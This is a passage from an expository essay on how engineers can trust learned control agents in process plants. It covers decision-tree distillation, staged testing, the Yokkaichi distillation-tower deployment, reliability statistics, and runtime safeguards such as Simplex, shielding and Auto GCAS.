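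Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and have a tree imitate it, a process called distillation. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Train a network by trial and error, and obtain its estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s.
2. Run the network and record each state together with the action it chose.
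3. Give each state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward if the network stays in control and the minimum is for the worst available action.
4. Draw a sample from the records in proportion to these weights, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let the tree take control. For every state it reaches, record what the network would have done, add this to the records and go back to step 3.
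6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network does not. If the tree lets the tower's level fall to 15 per cent, which the network never did, the first set of records contains no example of how to recover.

The weights in step 3 direct the tree's limited number of questions to the states where the choice of move matters most. Suppose that in steady running, the network predicts a reward of 100, which the worst move would reduce to 98, so the weight is 2. With the level at 15 per cent, the network predicts 90, which the worst move would reduce to 10, so the weight is 80. VIPER draws the second state 40 times as often. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score, while an otherwise similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

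*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree cannot approximate the network well, the tree's policy performs poorly.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a tree only to explain the original agent, so Rudin's objection applies. The objection does not apply when the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the policy that runs.

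### Checking the leaves

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of input values, such as all states with a level below 45 per cent and a feed rate above 10 tonnes an hour. In an ordinary tree the action is the same throughout the box, so a program can check a finite list of boxes instead of an unlimited number of states.

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, check and correct a decision tree that sets a building's thermostat. They require the setting to be below the room's temperature when the room is too warm, and above it when the room is too cold. Suppose a leaf of the tree sets the thermostat to 25 °C whenever the room is above 24 °C. In winter, a room at 24.5 °C is already too warm, and this leaf would heat it further. The program finds such leaves and corrects them. In this example, a setting of 23 °C would be right for every temperature the leaf covers. When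 the room is already comfortable, An and colleagues can only estimate the probability that it stays comfortable, because this depends on the weather and on how many people come in.

Proving that a tree controls a process safely also requires a model of the process. Bastani and colleagues had one for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 test games. Using a verification program, they then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree, ran the program again, and proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

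The original network did not fail from that position, so distillation had introduced the fault. But the researchers could not tell whether the network failed from other positions. They also timed how long it took to calculate how far the readings could change before the chosen action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the large Pong tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states, and a fifth still had no answer after an hour. These timings are from 2018, and the gap may be smaller now.

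### What readability costs

The cost in the VIPER experiments depended on the task.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The first three scores are the maximum. A controller in these games chooses among two or three actions, so a tree only has to find the boundaries between them. The running robot needs finely graded movements, and its tree scored 4 per cent less than the network despite having thousands of nodes.

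An ordinary tree has a fixed action in each leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth response in steps. The proportional part of a PID controller is a single multiplication. A tree that copies it in steps of one point over a range of 50 points needs 50 leaves, and if the action depends smoothly on two measurements, it needs 2,500. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another effect of the steps. Its tree does not hold the pole exactly upright as the network does, and can switch the direction of the force back and forth. In a plant, a controller that did this would wear out the valve, even if its average score were good.

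Putting a formula in each leaf of a decision tree, instead of a fixed value, can remove the steps in its output. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) uses trees to imitate a predictive controller that sets the flow into a stirred chemical reactor. A tree with at most four leaves and a fixed flow in each had an average error of 1.87 litres a minute. With a formula in each leaf, the error was 0.06, and Mitrai reports that the reactor ran about as well as under the original controller. The tree had only one input, the concentration in the tank.

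A decision tree can even outperform the network it was distilled from. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment is connected. They ran 100 tests of up to three weeks each. The grid lasted to the end in 3 tests without intervention, 37 with the network in control and 59 with a 199-node tree in control.

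That doesn't mean readability made the controller better. The network was only partly trained and still chose somewhat at random between similar actions, whereas the tree always made the same choice in the same state. The researchers had also fitted the tree only to states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. The task was easier than it sounds, because two of the 219 actions dominated the network's choices. A single leaf of the tree covered about 90 per cent of the recorded cases. In one run, the tree briefly pushed a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit, which its high average score does not reflect.

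In the building study, An and colleagues report that their tree saved 68.4 per cent more energy than the best earlier learned method, but some of this advantage probably comes from removing that method's randomness. The earlier method relied on random search, and in the same weather it had a more than 10 per cent chance of choosing the highest heating setting, 22 °C, and a similar chance of choosing the lowest, 15 °C.

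On this evidence, readable models lose little performance when a few actions recur and the boundaries between them are simple, but they lose more when the best action varies smoothly with several inputs at once, as on the wind farm. The best setting for the tower's steam valve also varies this way, so an engineer should expect either to lose some performance or to need a model with curves or formulas.

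### When a tree stops being readable

An engineer who spends five minutes on each leaf can review the 100 leaves of the power-grid tree in about a day. The large Pong tree has 385 leaves and would take her four days. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils trees with about 4,200 leaves and 50 inputs, each of which would take her nearly nine weeks. By the end, she would hardly remember the first leaves well enough to notice a contradiction. A program can still check such a tree, but then the engineer relies on the program and on the properties somebody chose to check.

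An operator who asks about one decision has an easier task because she only has to follow one path, which has at most 20 questions even in the tree with 4,200 leaves. Rudin similarly argues that individual decisions from a large logical model can still have short explanations. So the operator on shift may be able to read a tree that is too large for the engineer who has to approve all of it.

Some trees are larger than they need to be. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, add a question only where the tree differs most from the network, instead of making every branch equally deep. In a simulated two-week test on a heat pump, trees with enough questions came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size. The number of leaves needed depends on the task.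 *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that eight were enough to cross a small grid of ice and holes, but swinging a pole upright and balancing it took at least 128.

Size is also an imperfect measure of readability. Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret, and did not test this on readers. Mitrai's tree has only four leaves, but the formula in one of them is

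flow = 71.983 + 1.088·eˣ − 0.407·x²·eˣ + 0.421·x·e^(1/x)

where x is the concentration. For every concentration in that leaf, it comes to almost exactly 75 litres a minute. The rule is simply to hold the flow constant, which an engineer could not guess from the formula. Mitrai explains that several formulas fitted equally well, and the program happened to choose this one. She would need to plot it, as she would with an additive model.

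### Inputs that mean something

A readable structure is no help if the reader doesn't know what the inputs are. A method called SILVER summarises a learned agent as a weighted sum. For one agent that balances a pole on a cart, *ReShap* (2026) prints SILVER's result as

−0.193·(position) − 0.523·(speed) − (angle) − (turning speed) + 0.0014

The agent pushes one way when the sum is positive and the other way when it is negative. An engineer can see that the angle counts about five times as much per unit as the position and judge whether that is sensible. For a video-game agent, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a sum that begins 7.37 + 0.000277·x₂ − 0.000194·x₄ and has six more terms. This sum is just as simple in form, but the engineer cannot judge it because x₂ and x₄ have no names. In *ReShap*, which covers similar games,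 the inputs are 16 features that another neural network computes from the screen.

Plants have an advantage here because most of their inputs are named measurements. They lose this advantage if developers compress hundreds of readings into a few combined variables before fitting the tree. A reader can also miss an error in an input that a learned model estimates. For example, the waste-store rover's vision model could mistake a shadow for a drum.

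The names must also make physical sense in their rules. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree on how the equipment was connected. They think operators may find the tree easier to check, because operators also think about switching in terms of connections. But the same connections can occur with very different loads, and the tree might choose an action that suited only the loads in its training data. An engineer who reads the tree can see that a branch does not include the load, and can test that branch with a heavily loaded line.

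## The case for trust through testing

Anaesthetists use drugs even though researchers still don't fully understand how they affect the brain, and passengers board aircraft without knowing how the pilot makes decisions. They accept this because the drugs and the pilots have passed demanding tests and have a track record. Advocates of testing want to judge agents in the same way. If an agent has controlled the steam valve well in tests of every upset that engineers could devise, and then in the plant itself, advocates consider this better evidence than anyone's opinion of its rules or explanations.

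There are good reasons to base trust on testing. A test on the tower measures level and purity directly, whereas someone who reads a policy has to predict its effect on both. The same test works for a rule list, a decision tree, a neural network or a human operator, so a plant can compare them. An outsider can also repeat it without relying on the developer's account of the design. Researchers have given air traffic control agents the same examination that trainee controllers take.

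However, a pass in an examination written for people is weaker evidence about an agent than about a pilot. An examiner who watches a pilot handle an engine failure at 3,000 feet can assume that she would also handle one at 3,500, because people's skills usually carry over to similar situations. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this, so an agent needs far more test cases than a person does.

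### Stages of testing

Engineers usually test an agent in stages, each of which gives it more influence over the plant. For an agent on the tower's steam valve, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Faults it can reveal | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Bad reactions to upsets that are too rare or dangerous to cause in the plant | The agent breaks a limit in any upset on a list that engineers wrote beforehand |
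| Replay of past data | Trouble with noisy sensors, missing readings and faults the plant has really had | The agent moves the valve the wrong way in a recorded upset, or makes a move nobody can account for |
| Shadow mode | Trouble with late or lost readings, and with the plant's present condition | The agent keeps issuing moves from old readings, or often disagrees with operators and nobody knows why |
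| Advisory mode | Harmful effects of the agent's moves on the process | Accepted moves make the level swing, or operators keep rejecting the same kind of move |
| Limited closed loop | Swings that build up as the agent reacts to its own earlier moves, and bad handovers to the operator | An interlock trips, or an operator takes over and engineers can't find the cause |
| Routine use | Problems that come with the seasons, fouling or a new feedstock | Control gets worse, or the plant changes beyond what engineers have tested, and operators return to the earlier controller |

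A simulator can produce a thousand feed failures in an afternoon, but it contains only what its developers put into it. If they left out sticking valves, the agent will never be tested on them. Even a very large number of runs can miss an important flaw. Lincoln Laboratory simulated two million encounters, yet TCAS version 7 still entered service with a flaw that contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen.

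Replay uses real data, but the data reflect the operator's decisions, not the agent's. Suppose the agent tends to close the steam valve one point too far. In the plant, liquid would slowly build up in the base. In a replay, the next reading reflects what the operator did that day, so the agent starts every minute from the operator's level and its error never accumulates. Shadow mode has the same weakness, because nobody acts on the agent's moves there either. It does add the live connection, with delays and dropouts that a cleaned archive may omit.

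In advisory mode, the process responds to the agent's decisions for the first time, but only to those the operator accepts. If operators accept 950 of 1,000 recommendations and the tower runs well, that result reflects the combined performance of the agent and the operators. It doesn't show what the 50 rejected moves would have done, and one of them might have emptied the tower. Engineers should therefore record each rejected move with the operator's reason and try it in the simulator. Automation bias can also lead operators to reject too few recommendations.

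In a limited closed-loop trial, the agent acts without an operator screening its actions first. But people watch the agent unusually closely during such a trial, so the trial doesn't show how quickly they would notice a fault two years later. Neither a short trial nor several years of routine use is likely to include the rarest upsets.

Engineers need to set the stopping conditions before they see any results. Otherwise, a team that has worked on an agent for a year can nearly always find a reason to discount a bad run.

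### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, went through most of these stages with a learned agent on a distillation tower at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The tower separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. According to Control Global, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The company had failed to automate these valves with its existing control systems, partly because rain and snow could change the outdoor temperature suddenly.

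Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, started the project in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). They built a simulator from the plant's design information, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming) produced a controller by trial and error (Yokogawa, 2022). Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, explained in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* that it needed only about 30 learning trials because Yokogawa had built its knowledge of plant control into it. Much more testing followed these training trials.

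The engineers ran the controller on past operating data to check whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. They then ran it on live data, and also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. When its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team sent it back for more training. ENEOS is therefore weak support for the idea that a good record can replace understanding, because the engineers rejected some behaviour they couldn't explain even though it might have passed a performance test. The companies have not said how often this happened or what the behaviour was.

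For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

The controller then worked the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa made the slightly weaker claim at the time that "basically, no human intervention was required". Operators were still nervous after six months with the recommendations. In Yokogawa's account, a member of the plant's production team recalls operators phoning several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. He presumably told them to leave it on, so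 the absence of takeovers partly reflects his decision.

A new version of the controller started operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over the following year it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant would be smaller. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. In 2026, Sakura said that the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. According to Kanokogi, people still have to monitor the tower from the control room, as they do with conventional controllers.

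All of these results come from the two companies. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Hydrocarbon Processing interviewed a Yokogawa manager about his own invention. An outside firm, IoT Analytics, checked the claim that this was a world first, not how well the controller works. The scientific papers Yokogawa cites, from 2018 and 2020, concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

A Japanese government document, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), is closer to an outside account. It confirms that the developers trained the controller on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real equipment. It also lists their requirements for the controller, such as keeping its output within the range the equipment could safely tolerate. But it dates from March 2021, before the closed-loop trial, and contains no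 results. It is also less independent than it looks, because two managers who set up the project had, according to Yokogawa, served together on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines for assessing AI in plants.

The basic claim is still believable, because a plant that sells high-purity butadiene would have little reason to keep a controller for four years if it often spoiled the product. But none of these accounts gives the number of alarms, interlock trips or hours out of service, which an engineer at another plant would want to see before relying on the example.

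### How much a clean record proves

A member of the production team at Yokkaichi put the controller's reliability at 100 per cent. The records support a much weaker claim. If an agent fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). The highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

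e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same formula, known as the rule of three, for side effects. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a stroke, the drug could still be causing one in every 1,000. For an agent, the formula gives these limits:

| Hours without a failure | Calendar time | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | 35 days | one per 280 hours |
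| 8,766 | 1 year | one per 2,900 hours |
| 35,064 | 4 years | one per 11,700 hours |
| 300,000 | 34 years | one per 100,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 342 years | one per million hours |

An agent that failed every 12 days on average would still have a one in 20 chance of completing a 35-day trial without a failure. The true failure rate at Yokkaichi may be far lower than that, but the trial alone can't show it. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the highest rate SIL 1 allows, an agent would have to run for 34 years without failing. If it failed once, it would need about 54 years of testing in total.

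These figures also depend on several assumptions. Test conditions have to resemble the agent's working conditions, and a trial in January and February doesn't cover summer. The failure rate has to stay constant, but a heat exchanger may foul over months and make failure steadily more likely. The agent has to stay the same. Someone also has to notice every failure, and one may be missed if a level gauge sticks and the tower looks normal on the screen.

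Sakura's figures cover manual takeovers and product outside its specification, whereas the SIL scale covers dangerous failures. A nervous operator may take over from an agent that is working perfectly. An agent can also make a dangerous move that no operator notices, because the level recovers by luck or the interlock acts first. The 840 hours without a takeover therefore give a bound only on takeovers, of one per 280 hours. A bound on dangerous failures requires defining them and then searching the plant's records for them, including the occasions when an interlock acted.

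### Butler and Finelli's objection

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could test software for long enough to show that it was fit for the most critical jobs. They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Their list of life-critical applications included industrial plant control.

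They also considered whether developers could save time through reliability growth modelling, which means fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one earlier experiment, each correction cut a program's failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But each remaining fault is harder to find than the one before, and at ten inputs per second, testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

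Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by working out what a failure-free record implies about future reliability. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). After four years without a failure, she would have even odds of another four. To be 95 per cent confident of one more year without a failure, she would need a failure-free record of 19 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

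Moderate reliability may be enough for some agents. Butler and Finelli define it as a failure rate between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, and direct their argument at stricter requirements. Four years without a failure give an upper bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is within the moderate range. That might be acceptable on the tower if an independent interlock shuts off the steam when the agent fails, but not if the agent is the only thing that keeps the heater from running dry.

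In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also defends measurement. He argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He concludes that developers who merely follow a standard that doesn't require quantification may miss chances to reduce risk.

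### Running the simulator faster

Butler and Finelli acknowledged that slow systems are easier to test, provided that a tester can run each case much faster than real time. For the same target of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, and a tenth of a second per test, they calculated the following:

| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
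| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 16 months |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They did not find this very encouraging, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input and a tester has to determine whether each answer was correct. They also considered such systems outside the scope of their paper, which was about real-time software such as flight controls.

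Chemical plants can be slow, however. If an agent makes a move every 15 minutes, about as often as the operators at Yokkaichi did, the 300,000 hours (34 years) of operation needed for a rate of 10⁻⁵ contain 1.2 million moves. A computer that can simulate each 15-minute interval in a tenth of a second would get through them in 33 hours. Checking the moves would also be easy, because the level in the simulated tower would show whether each one was harmful.

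But this bound applies only to the simulated tower. The real agent's failure rate could be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate at which the plant enters states that the simulator models badly. If the plant enters such a state once in 10,000 hours, and the agent may fail each time, no amount of simulation can bring the bound on the real failure rate below one per 10,000 hours. After the first few days of computing, testers would learn more by improving the simulator than by running it for longer.

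Engineers can check a simulator by giving it the valve positions from last year's records and comparing its levels and temperatures with the real ones. They can also vary the quantities they are unsure of, such as heat loss or valve friction, and reject an agent that works for only one set of values. Testing on a second simulator built by a different team would also help, because an agent may have learned to exploit a mistake in the first one. At Yokkaichi, the developers avoided part of this problem by testing on plant data.

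The plant's behaviour in rare upsets is the hardest part to check. Companies interviewed for METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a Japanese casebook on new safety technology in industrial plants, pointed out that some equipment malfunctions about once a year at most, so there is little data on abnormal conditions. They suggested filling the gap with simulators and physical models. This is reasonable, but engineers then depend most on the simulator in the conditions where they have the fewest records to compare it with.

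### Looking for failures deliberately

Most of those 300,000 simulated hours would be uneventful. Testers can save effort by causing upsets much more often than they occur in the plant and correcting for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a feed pump trips during a cold snap about once in 100,000 hours. The testers run 1,000 simulations of one hour each and cause this upset in 100 of them. The tower runs dry in 20 of those 100 and in none of the others. They have made the upset 10,000 times as frequent as it really is, so the estimated failure rate is

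(20 / 1,000) / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

Ordinary simulation would have taken an average of 500,000 simulated hours to produce one of these failures. But the estimated failure rate covers only the upset the testers thought of, and it depends on their figure of once in 100,000 hours for how often that upset occurs. If the pump trips in cold weather ten times as often as they believe, the failure rate is also ten times as high.

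In adaptive stress testing, which researchers have used on the aircraft system ACAS X, a second learned program chooses the disturbances, so the testers don't have to. It earns a reward for bringing the aircraft close to a collision and loses some of that reward for using very unlikely disturbances. On the tower, such a program could vary the feed, the weather and the errors in the gauges until it found a plausible way to empty the base.

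When a search like this finds a failure, it gives engineers a specific sequence of events that they can replay, investigate and add to their tests. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The 3/n formula doesn't apply, because the program picked its cases to cause trouble rather than sampling at random from what happens in the plant. The engineers also can't tell from the result alone whether the agent is safe or the search was poor. One way to check the search is to plant a known fault in a copy of the agent and see whether the search finds it.

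### Prior evidence, fleets and second opinions

An engineer assessing an agent usually starts with other evidence, such as a formal proof, a review of the design or the record of similar products. This evidence can shorten a test, but how much it helps depends on how reliable the agent is claimed to be. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent fails once in 1,000 hours or once in a million. After 840 hours without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, and after four years without one it is practically zero. If the two possible rates are instead once in 100,000 hours and once in a million, four years without a failure reduce the probability of the worse rate only from 50 to 42 per cent. If she is then confident of the better rate, nearly all of that confidence must have come from what she believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini judged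 this kind of prior evidence too weak to support claims of extreme reliability.

Running many copies of an agent accumulates operating hours faster: a hundred identical agents on a hundred identical towers would reach 300,000 hours in about four months. This method suits mass-produced equipment such as lifts or compressors, but distillation towers differ in size, feed and instruments. ENEOS's controller learned on a simulator of one tower, so its hours would be weak evidence of safety on others. The copies would also share every fault. If they all handle sudden frost badly, a test from May to August will not reveal it, and the first cold night may affect many plants at once.

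A plant could also install two agents and act only when they agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the agents failed independently. In that case, two agents that each failed once in 1,000 decisions would fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli rejected this calculation for software in general, because experiments with separately written programs did not support the assumption of independence. Two networks trained in the same simulator are even less likely to fail independently, since both have learned from the same simulator errors.

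### Testing again after an update

Strictly, an agent's record applies only to the version that produced it. If engineers retrain an agent every month, no version will run for more than about 730 hours, and a month without failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only one per 240 hours. Reliability growth models include data from earlier versions on the assumption that each correction improves the program, which is doubtful for a retrained neural network.

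Engineers can sometimes apply part of an old version's operating record to a new one. Suppose the old version controlled a valve for four years and made about 140,000 decisions. Engineers can give the new version the same measurements and compare its moves with the old ones. If every move matches, the new version would have produced the same record, so the old hours count for it too. If the versions differ in one decision out of a thousand, engineers can examine those roughly 140 cases in a simulator, because the plant's records can't show what would have happened after a different move. This comparison doesn't test either version in states the plant never entered, so engineers also have to rerun the full list of simulated upsets.

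After that, a new version should go through shadow mode and a short advisory period while the old one stays in control. The plant can then return to the old version if the new one performs poorly, as staff at Yokkaichi planned to do with the model they were developing. Vendors have a commercial reason to shorten this process. Kanokogi said in 2022 that Yokogawa's next task was to streamline its three steps so that customers could test and deploy the technology as quickly as possible.

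It is unclear whether the ENEOS controller has run as a single version. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but the company's later account describes a new, more stable version starting after the 2022 shutdown. Perhaps the first statement refers to a different shutdown, or to what the old model could have done. If the later account is right, the 840 hours and the years that followed belong to different versions and should not be added together. Any further replacement since then would shorten the current version's record, and the bound of one failure per 11,700 hours would apply only if a single version had run for the full four years.

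## The case for a learned agent inside rule-based limits

Even a long series of tests leaves some states that an agent has never encountered. Some engineers therefore surround a learned agent with a simpler system that they can verify, rather than trying to prove that the agent always behaves well. The simpler system blocks an action or takes control before the agent does harm. If this safeguard always works, nobody needs to understand the network that controls the steam valve.

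This arrangement also makes testing more practical. Suppose a plant can accept one accident per 100,000 hours. An agent on its own would have to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. If a monitor and a backup catch 99 out of 100 dangerous moves, the agent can make one dangerous move per 1,000 hours. Testing could support these two figures with about 3,000 hours (four months) without a dangerous move and 300 trials in which the backup worked every time. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. But the engineer can multiply the two rates only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the agent does.

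### A backup that can always take over

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified, a simple backup controller that has, and a switching rule that determines which one is in control. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

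The switching rule depends on which states are recoverable, meaning states from which the backup can still keep the process within its limits. The backup must take over before the process leaves those states, because switching after a limit is broken is too late.

Take a tank whose level must not go above 90 per cent. The level can rise by 2 points a minute at most, and the backup needs 3 minutes to stop the rise. In those 3 minutes the tank can gain 6 points, so the backup must take over at 84 per cent. If the monitor checks the level only once a minute, the tank may gain another 2 points between checks, and the threshold falls to 82. In general:

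takeover level = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time the backup needs) − largest sensor error

An engineer can check this rule by hand, and it holds whatever the agent does with the inlet valve, as long as the plant doesn't change. If someone fits a larger pump that can raise the level by 3 percentage points a minute, a backup that starts at 84 per cent may let the tank reach 93 per cent.

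The rule also needs a safe state that the backup can bring the system to. A tank can stop filling and a distillation tower can shut down, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop. Even in a plant, the safe state may be expensive, because the backup can protect people and equipment only by cutting production.

### Removing unsafe actions before the agent chooses

In shielding, a program works out which actions are safe in the current state and offers the agent only those. The agent then picks the one it rates highest. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues set out the method for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They also described a variant in which the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

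Suppose an agent adds feed to the same tank in batches that raise the level by 2, 4 or 8 percentage points. After each batch, another unit may drain into the tank and raise the level by up to 3 more points before anyone can empty it. The level is now 84 per cent.

| Batch | Level after the batch | Highest level after the drain | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 86 % | 89 % | Yes |
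| 4 points | 88 % | 91 % | No |
| 8 points | 92 % | 95 % | No |

The middle row shows why a shield has to look ahead. A level of 88 per cent is within the limit, but the agent could no longer be sure of staying there. To find such states in advance, a program starts with the set W₀ of all states within the limits and repeatedly removes the ones with no way out:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : at least one action in s leads only to states in Wₖ }

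When a round removes no states, those that remain are the ones from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. This method resembles model checking and, like it, becomes difficult when there are many states.

Developers can also use a shield during training, so that the agent never practises an unsafe move. But the agent may then not learn to avoid danger by itself, because the shield always blocked unsafe moves. If engineers later loosened the shield, they would be running an agent they had not really tested.

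### One faulty sensor for both

If the level sensor reads 5 points low, the monitor still switches to the backup at a reading of 84, but the tank is really at 89 per cent. The level can rise another 6 points before the backup stops it, so it can reach 95 per cent, 5 points over the limit. This can happen even though the switching rule, the backup and the proof are all correct.

The engineer can allow for the error by switching at 79, but a sensor that drifts by a point a week will use up that allowance in five weeks. Giving the monitor its own sensor is safer, preferably one of another type, because a second gauge from the same manufacturer may foul in the same way.

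Sharing a sensor also invalidates the calculation that made this approach attractive. Suppose one in ten of the agent's dangerous moves comes from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then misses all of those and 1 per cent of the others, or 10.9 per cent in total. The accident rate rises from one per 100,000 hours to about one per 9,200 hours.

A trial at the Swedish research institute RISE shows how an agent can stay within its limits and still miss a fault of this kind. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reports that AI agents monitored drying in a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings, and none of the models RISE tested identified the fault. The wrong readings led to damaged timber, and no alarm went off. The magazine doesn't name the models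 or give the number of runs, so the trial is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often.

Limits on the agents' requests could hardly have helped, because the agents could damage the timber without requesting anything unusual. If a sensor reads too wet, for example, the kiln keeps drying until the wood cracks, even though every setting may be normal. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that what an agent's tools let it see limits how good it can be, and what they let it do limits how dangerous it can be. Request limits restrict only an agent's actions, and the problem in the kiln was the information the agent received.

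RISE is working on descriptions to accompany the data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits and which values are reasonable there. A temperature of 50 degrees, for example, is normal in a timber kiln but alarming in a cooling system. These descriptions should help an agent reject absurd readings. They are less likely to expose a slow drift from one reasonable value to another, because detecting that takes a second source of information. For a load with 10 tonnes of dry wood, that source could be a scale. Each percentage point of moisture (measured against the dry weight) is 100 kg of water, so a sensor error of 5 points would appear as a discrepancy of half a tonne.

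The kiln work belongs to a project called OTTO. The project includes pilots in real environments before it ends in April 2029, according to its funder's description (Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, 2026), so there may eventually be results from working equipment.

### Limits around a fighter pilot

The US Air Force has put this kind of limit around human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the Air Force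 credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

The pilot here plays the role of the learned agent. Nobody has verified the pilot's decisions, and the recovery doesn't depend on understanding them. The pilot and the system also fail for different reasons, since a pilot's blackout doesn't affect the terrain map. The kiln agents had no second, independent source of information about the wood.

Frequent interventions could still have ruined pilots' trust. Pilots would soon turn off a system that took the controls during every low pass, much as operators turn off predictive controllers they find puzzling. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore put doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until the last moment, by which time a pilot who is awake and intends to pull up will nearly always have done so. Because it waits, it will fail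 to prevent some crashes that an earlier intervention would have prevented.

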